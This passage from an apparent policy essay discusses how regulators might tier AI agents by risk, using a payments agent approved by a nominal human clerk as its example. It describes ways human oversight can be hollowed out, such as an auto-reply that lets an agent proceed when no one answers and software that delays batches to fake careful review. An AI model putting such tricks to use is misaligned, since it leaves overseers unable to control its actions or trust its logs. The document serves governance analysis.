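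The effect can be large when a formula multiplies impact by autonomy. *Recursive Governance* (2026) calculates an agent's risk score as

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is impact (up to 10), A is autonomy (up to 5) and T is the risk from the agent's tools (up to 20). A score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in the strictest tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lightest. Suppose the payments agent has an impact of 10 and a tool score of 15. With an autonomy rating of 5, it scores 36 and is in the strictest tier. If the clerk's approval brings the rating down to 1, it scores 12 and drops to the lightest. Even with the maximum tool score it would reach only 14.

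### Scoring autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose scoring an agent by inspecting its code without running it. This is cheap, and the agent cannot do damage during the evaluation. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework in which named settings control much of an agent's behaviour. Evaluators look for these settings and rate the agent's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The last column rates the payments agent, assuming it follows fixed steps, runs in an isolated container without a web browser, and shows its work on a dashboard.

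| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | Middle: has a preset payment tool |
| Environment | Limited access to the internet and computing resources | Access to the internet and the host computer | Lower |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | Fixed in advance | No set end | Lower |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | Lower |
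| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | Lower |

These ratings would make the payments agent less autonomous than any of the ten applications in the pilot. The method gives a preset tool a milder rating than the ability to run code, even if the tool sends £20,000 to a stranger. The container protects the company's computers but not the company's bank account, which the agent reaches through the bank's software interface. Cihon and colleagues found this kind of outside access hard to rate consistently.

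The five ratings are not added together, which limits how much autonomy a nominal human's presence can hide. The application GPT-Academic, for example, always consults the user, so it got the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement. But it got the highest ratings for actions, environment and orchestration, a difference that a single total would have obscured.

Three researchers rated the applications and agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness for classifying a payments agent, whose danger comes from a tool its developer added.

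The rating for human involvement depends mainly on the "human_input_mode" setting. When this is set to "always", the agent asks for input after every step. But a developer can supply an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers. The code can therefore receive the lowest autonomy rating with no person present. An agent that talks to the user can also run several others that never ask anyone for input. Cihon and colleagues warn that checking only for a human in the loop can miss this.

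By reading more of the code, an evaluator could find the automatic reply and the "approve all" button, and could check whether the clerk's screen displays the invoice next to the payment, but could not tell whether the clerk reads the screen. The number of payments covered by each approval would be a useful sixth attribute.

### Describing an agent on several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world. Goal complexity is how far an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

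To rate efficacy, they combine how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter.

| Effect on surroundings | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The profile rates a system's independence separately from its danger. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it affects nothing outside the game. A Waymo car gets 4 for both.

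A nominal human can affect two of the four ratings in this profile. If the clerk counts, the payments agent relies on a person for critical decisions, which suggests 3 for autonomy. The agent also acts through a human intermediary, so an intermediate effect gives it 3 for efficacy. If the clerk does not count, both ratings rise to 4. The efficacy rating of 4 treats a bank transfer like a physical action, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define physical environments by tangible objects, so software that moves money directly fits none of their three environments well. The clerk does not affect the other two ratings, which are perhaps 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality.

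Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not turn profiles into legal tiers, and a regulator who did would have to choose how to combine the ratings. The payments agent's average is 2.25 with the clerk and 2.75 without. Both averages look low because the agent does only one thing, even though that thing is sending money. A company could also lower the average by replacing a general agent with several narrow ones. A strict tier for every agent with an efficacy of 3 or more would include the payments agent either way, but a cut-off of 4 would include it only without the clerk. The simplest remedy is to rate both autonomy and efficacy as if the clerk always said yes.

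Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy ratings as rough guides and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. They also recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, since the same model can have a very different profile once it has new tools.

### Duties that apply at every tier

A regulator can also make the label matter less by applying some duties at every tier, because a company can't escape those duties by getting a lower label. If the strict tier costs a company £200,000 a year and £50,000 of that pays for duties that apply at every tier, a lower label saves £150,000 instead of £200,000.

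Incident reporting is a good candidate for a duty that applies to every tier. The company might have to report every payment above £10,000 that goes to the wrong account, whoever approved it. A program that only files receipts would never have to make such a report, so the duty would place very little burden on harmless systems. Waymo's proposal on Level 2 reports in California follows the same principle.

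If the company has to report only "AI errors", it can still leave out a bad payment by blaming the clerk who approved it. The duty to report should therefore depend on the outcome, and the report should record what the agent proposed and what the clerk changed. The regulator also needs the total number of payments, because three errors in 75,000 payments is a much lower error rate than three in 750.

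Singapore is introducing broad duties of this kind, though they concern risk management more than incident reports. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued final guidelines covering all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The requirements on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank would have to manage the payments agent's risks whether or not a clerk approved its transfers. But institutions may apply the guidelines in proportion to risk, so a low rating could still save them work.

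Hsu and colleagues note that American bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving banks to rely on their broader risk-management practices.

### Certainty against resistance to gaming

Drafters who define tiers without reference to a human still have to decide how precise the definitions should be. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) analyses this choice in general terms. He distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator sets afterwards, when applying them.

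A rule might put every agent that can send more than £10,000 in one payment into the strict tier. A company would then know its agent's tier before building it. But the rule would be overinclusive, because it would cover an agent that only moves money between the company's own accounts, and underinclusive, because it would miss one that can make any number of payments of £9,999. A standard might instead cover agents that "could cause serious financial loss". This would deal sensibly with both cases, but a company might learn its agent's tier only after a dispute.

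Kaplow compares rules and standards largely by cost. Someone has to work out what the law should require, either once, when drafting a rule, or repeatedly, when applying a standard. Suppose a rule costs £2 million to draft and £100 to apply to each agent, while a standard costs £200,000 to draft and £2,000 to apply. For 100 agents, the rule costs about £2 million and the standard £400,000. For 10,000 agents, the rule costs £3 million and the standard £20.2 million. Payments agents will probably be common and fairly similar, which favours a rule.

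Kaplow also separates this choice from the choice between simple and complex laws. Adding a daily limit of £50,000 makes the rule more complex but no less certain, and it stops the company from splitting its payments. However, companies can look for ways around each new limit, and drafters cannot anticipate them all. A sensible compromise is a detailed rule for ordinary cases, backed by a general standard for arrangements that defeat the rule's purpose.

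### General rules against avoidance

Tax law has long worked this way. In 1935 the US Supreme Court denied Evelyn Gregory a tax advantage from a company reorganisation that followed the wording of the statute but had no business purpose. Lawyers call this putting substance over form. For the payments agent, the test would be whether the clerk does anything besides lower the tier. The company might have a good answer, for example that the clerk deters false invoices.

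Hsu and colleagues keep the human's role in their scheme but apply a similar principle to it. An agent is in their tier T2 if a person approves every material action, and in T3 if it handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. If the approval logs show that the person accepts actions reflexively, they would classify the agent as T3 even if its settings require approval, so the clerk who spends four seconds on each payment would not keep it in T2.

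They also place the burden of proof on the institution. An agent whose claims lack evidence is "unprofiled", and its owner must fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk. This helps most when the agent gets the stricter treatment until its owner provides the evidence. If companies can classify themselves and provide evidence only when asked, a regulator that audits 10 of 200 companies will leave the other 190 in whatever tier they chose.

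Reclassification deals with changes after the first assessment. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a profile lapses after a fixed period (one month in their examples) or a material change, such as a new model, a more consequential power or the loss of an important control. A regulator could also count a departure from the clerk's declared role as a material change. But an agent might then change tier whenever the clerk had a busy month, and some duties take much longer than a month to put in place. Keeping the agent in the strict tier for at least a year after a breach of the declared role would be more practical and give the company a stronger reason to prevent one.

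A determined company could get around any of these rules. For example, its software could hold each batch open for two hours before accepting the clerk's approval, so that the log showed a long review. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have an incentive to seek favourable classifications, and say that pilots could test whether their countermeasures are enough.

### If supervision earns no relief

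The strongest objection to all this is that it removes a reason to supervise. It has four premises:

1. Careful supervision costs money.
2. Companies buy more of it when it earns them lighter duties.
3. Their other motives, such as avoiding losses and lawsuits, would not make up for losing that reward.
4. Careful supervision prevents enough harm that systems which have it need fewer other safeguards.

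If all four are true, ignoring the human when setting tiers will lead to less supervision and more harm, and needlessly burden companies that still supervise well.

The first premise is true. At two minutes per payment, the clerk's work would take ten hours a day. The table gives the company's yearly cost under three rules, assuming that careful review costs £60,000 a year, bulk approval £2,000 and the strict tier's duties £200,000. The figure for the third rule also assumes that passing a performance test costs £10,000, halves the cost of the duties and requires careful review.

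| Rule | No clerk | Bulk approval | Careful review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk's approval lowers the tier | £200,000 | £2,000 | £60,000 |
| Powers set the tier, with no relief | £200,000 | £202,000 | £260,000 |
| Powers set the tier, with relief for tested performance | £200,000 | £202,000 | £170,000 |

These invented figures show the problem with the second premise. A role-based tier does reward supervision, but the company chooses bulk approval because it is the cheapest kind that qualifies. If the system's powers set the tier and having a human reviewer earns no relief, the company dismisses the clerk and loses very little safety. The objection is much stronger against abolishing a rule that only careful reviewers can satisfy.

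The third premise depends on who bears the loss. The company loses its own money when the agent pays a fraudster, so it would keep a careful reviewer who saved it more than £60,000 a year. An employer loses much less when its software rejects a good applicant, and may never find out. The reward for supervision therefore matters most where the harm falls on outsiders.

The Allegheny County hotline study gives the fourth premise some support, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment counts against it. Record-keeping and security tests may still be necessary even if a reviewer catches most errors, because they deal with different failures.

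The second and third premises need a comparison of how much careful review companies pay for with and without a legal reward, and no such comparison seems to exist. Britain may provide one. Since February 2026, British lenders have had less to gain than French lenders from adding a reviewer, so researchers could compare how much time each country's reviewers spend on a file before and after the change. For the fourth premise, researchers would have to establish which safeguards a good reviewer can replace. Hsu and colleagues list related open questions, including which patterns in approval logs show careful review, and whether tests of reviewers' complacency predict how they respond to unusual cases in real work.

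One reply to the objection is to require supervision within the strict tier instead of moving supervised systems to a lower one. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes this for agents that write software in regulated industries. The risk of the work determines the tier, which determines the human's role. For the riskiest work, the agent stops until a person has reviewed its approach and recorded reasons for approving it. A person reviews the evidence again before deployment. Low-impact work runs automatically with monitoring. As with oversight under the EU AI Act, having a nominal reviewer would not exempt the company from the tier's other duties.

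The other reply is to lighten a system's duties if its measured performance is good, as in the table's last row. The company could meet that standard with a careful clerk, a list of verified accounts or a better agent, and would presumably choose the cheapest that worked. This also answers the complaint about needless burdens, because any system that performs well gets lighter duties.

But the regulator would have to specify how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to verify it. Suppose the limit is one misdirected payment in 10,000. By a statistical rule of thumb, the company would need about 30,000 payments without an error to show that it meets the limit, which takes 100 working days at 300 a day. It would need more if errors came in clusters, for example because one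 fraudster sent 50 invoices. The result would mean little if the company tested only its easiest suppliers. A small firm that pays 300 invoices a year would need a century, so it would have to rely on results pooled across firms.
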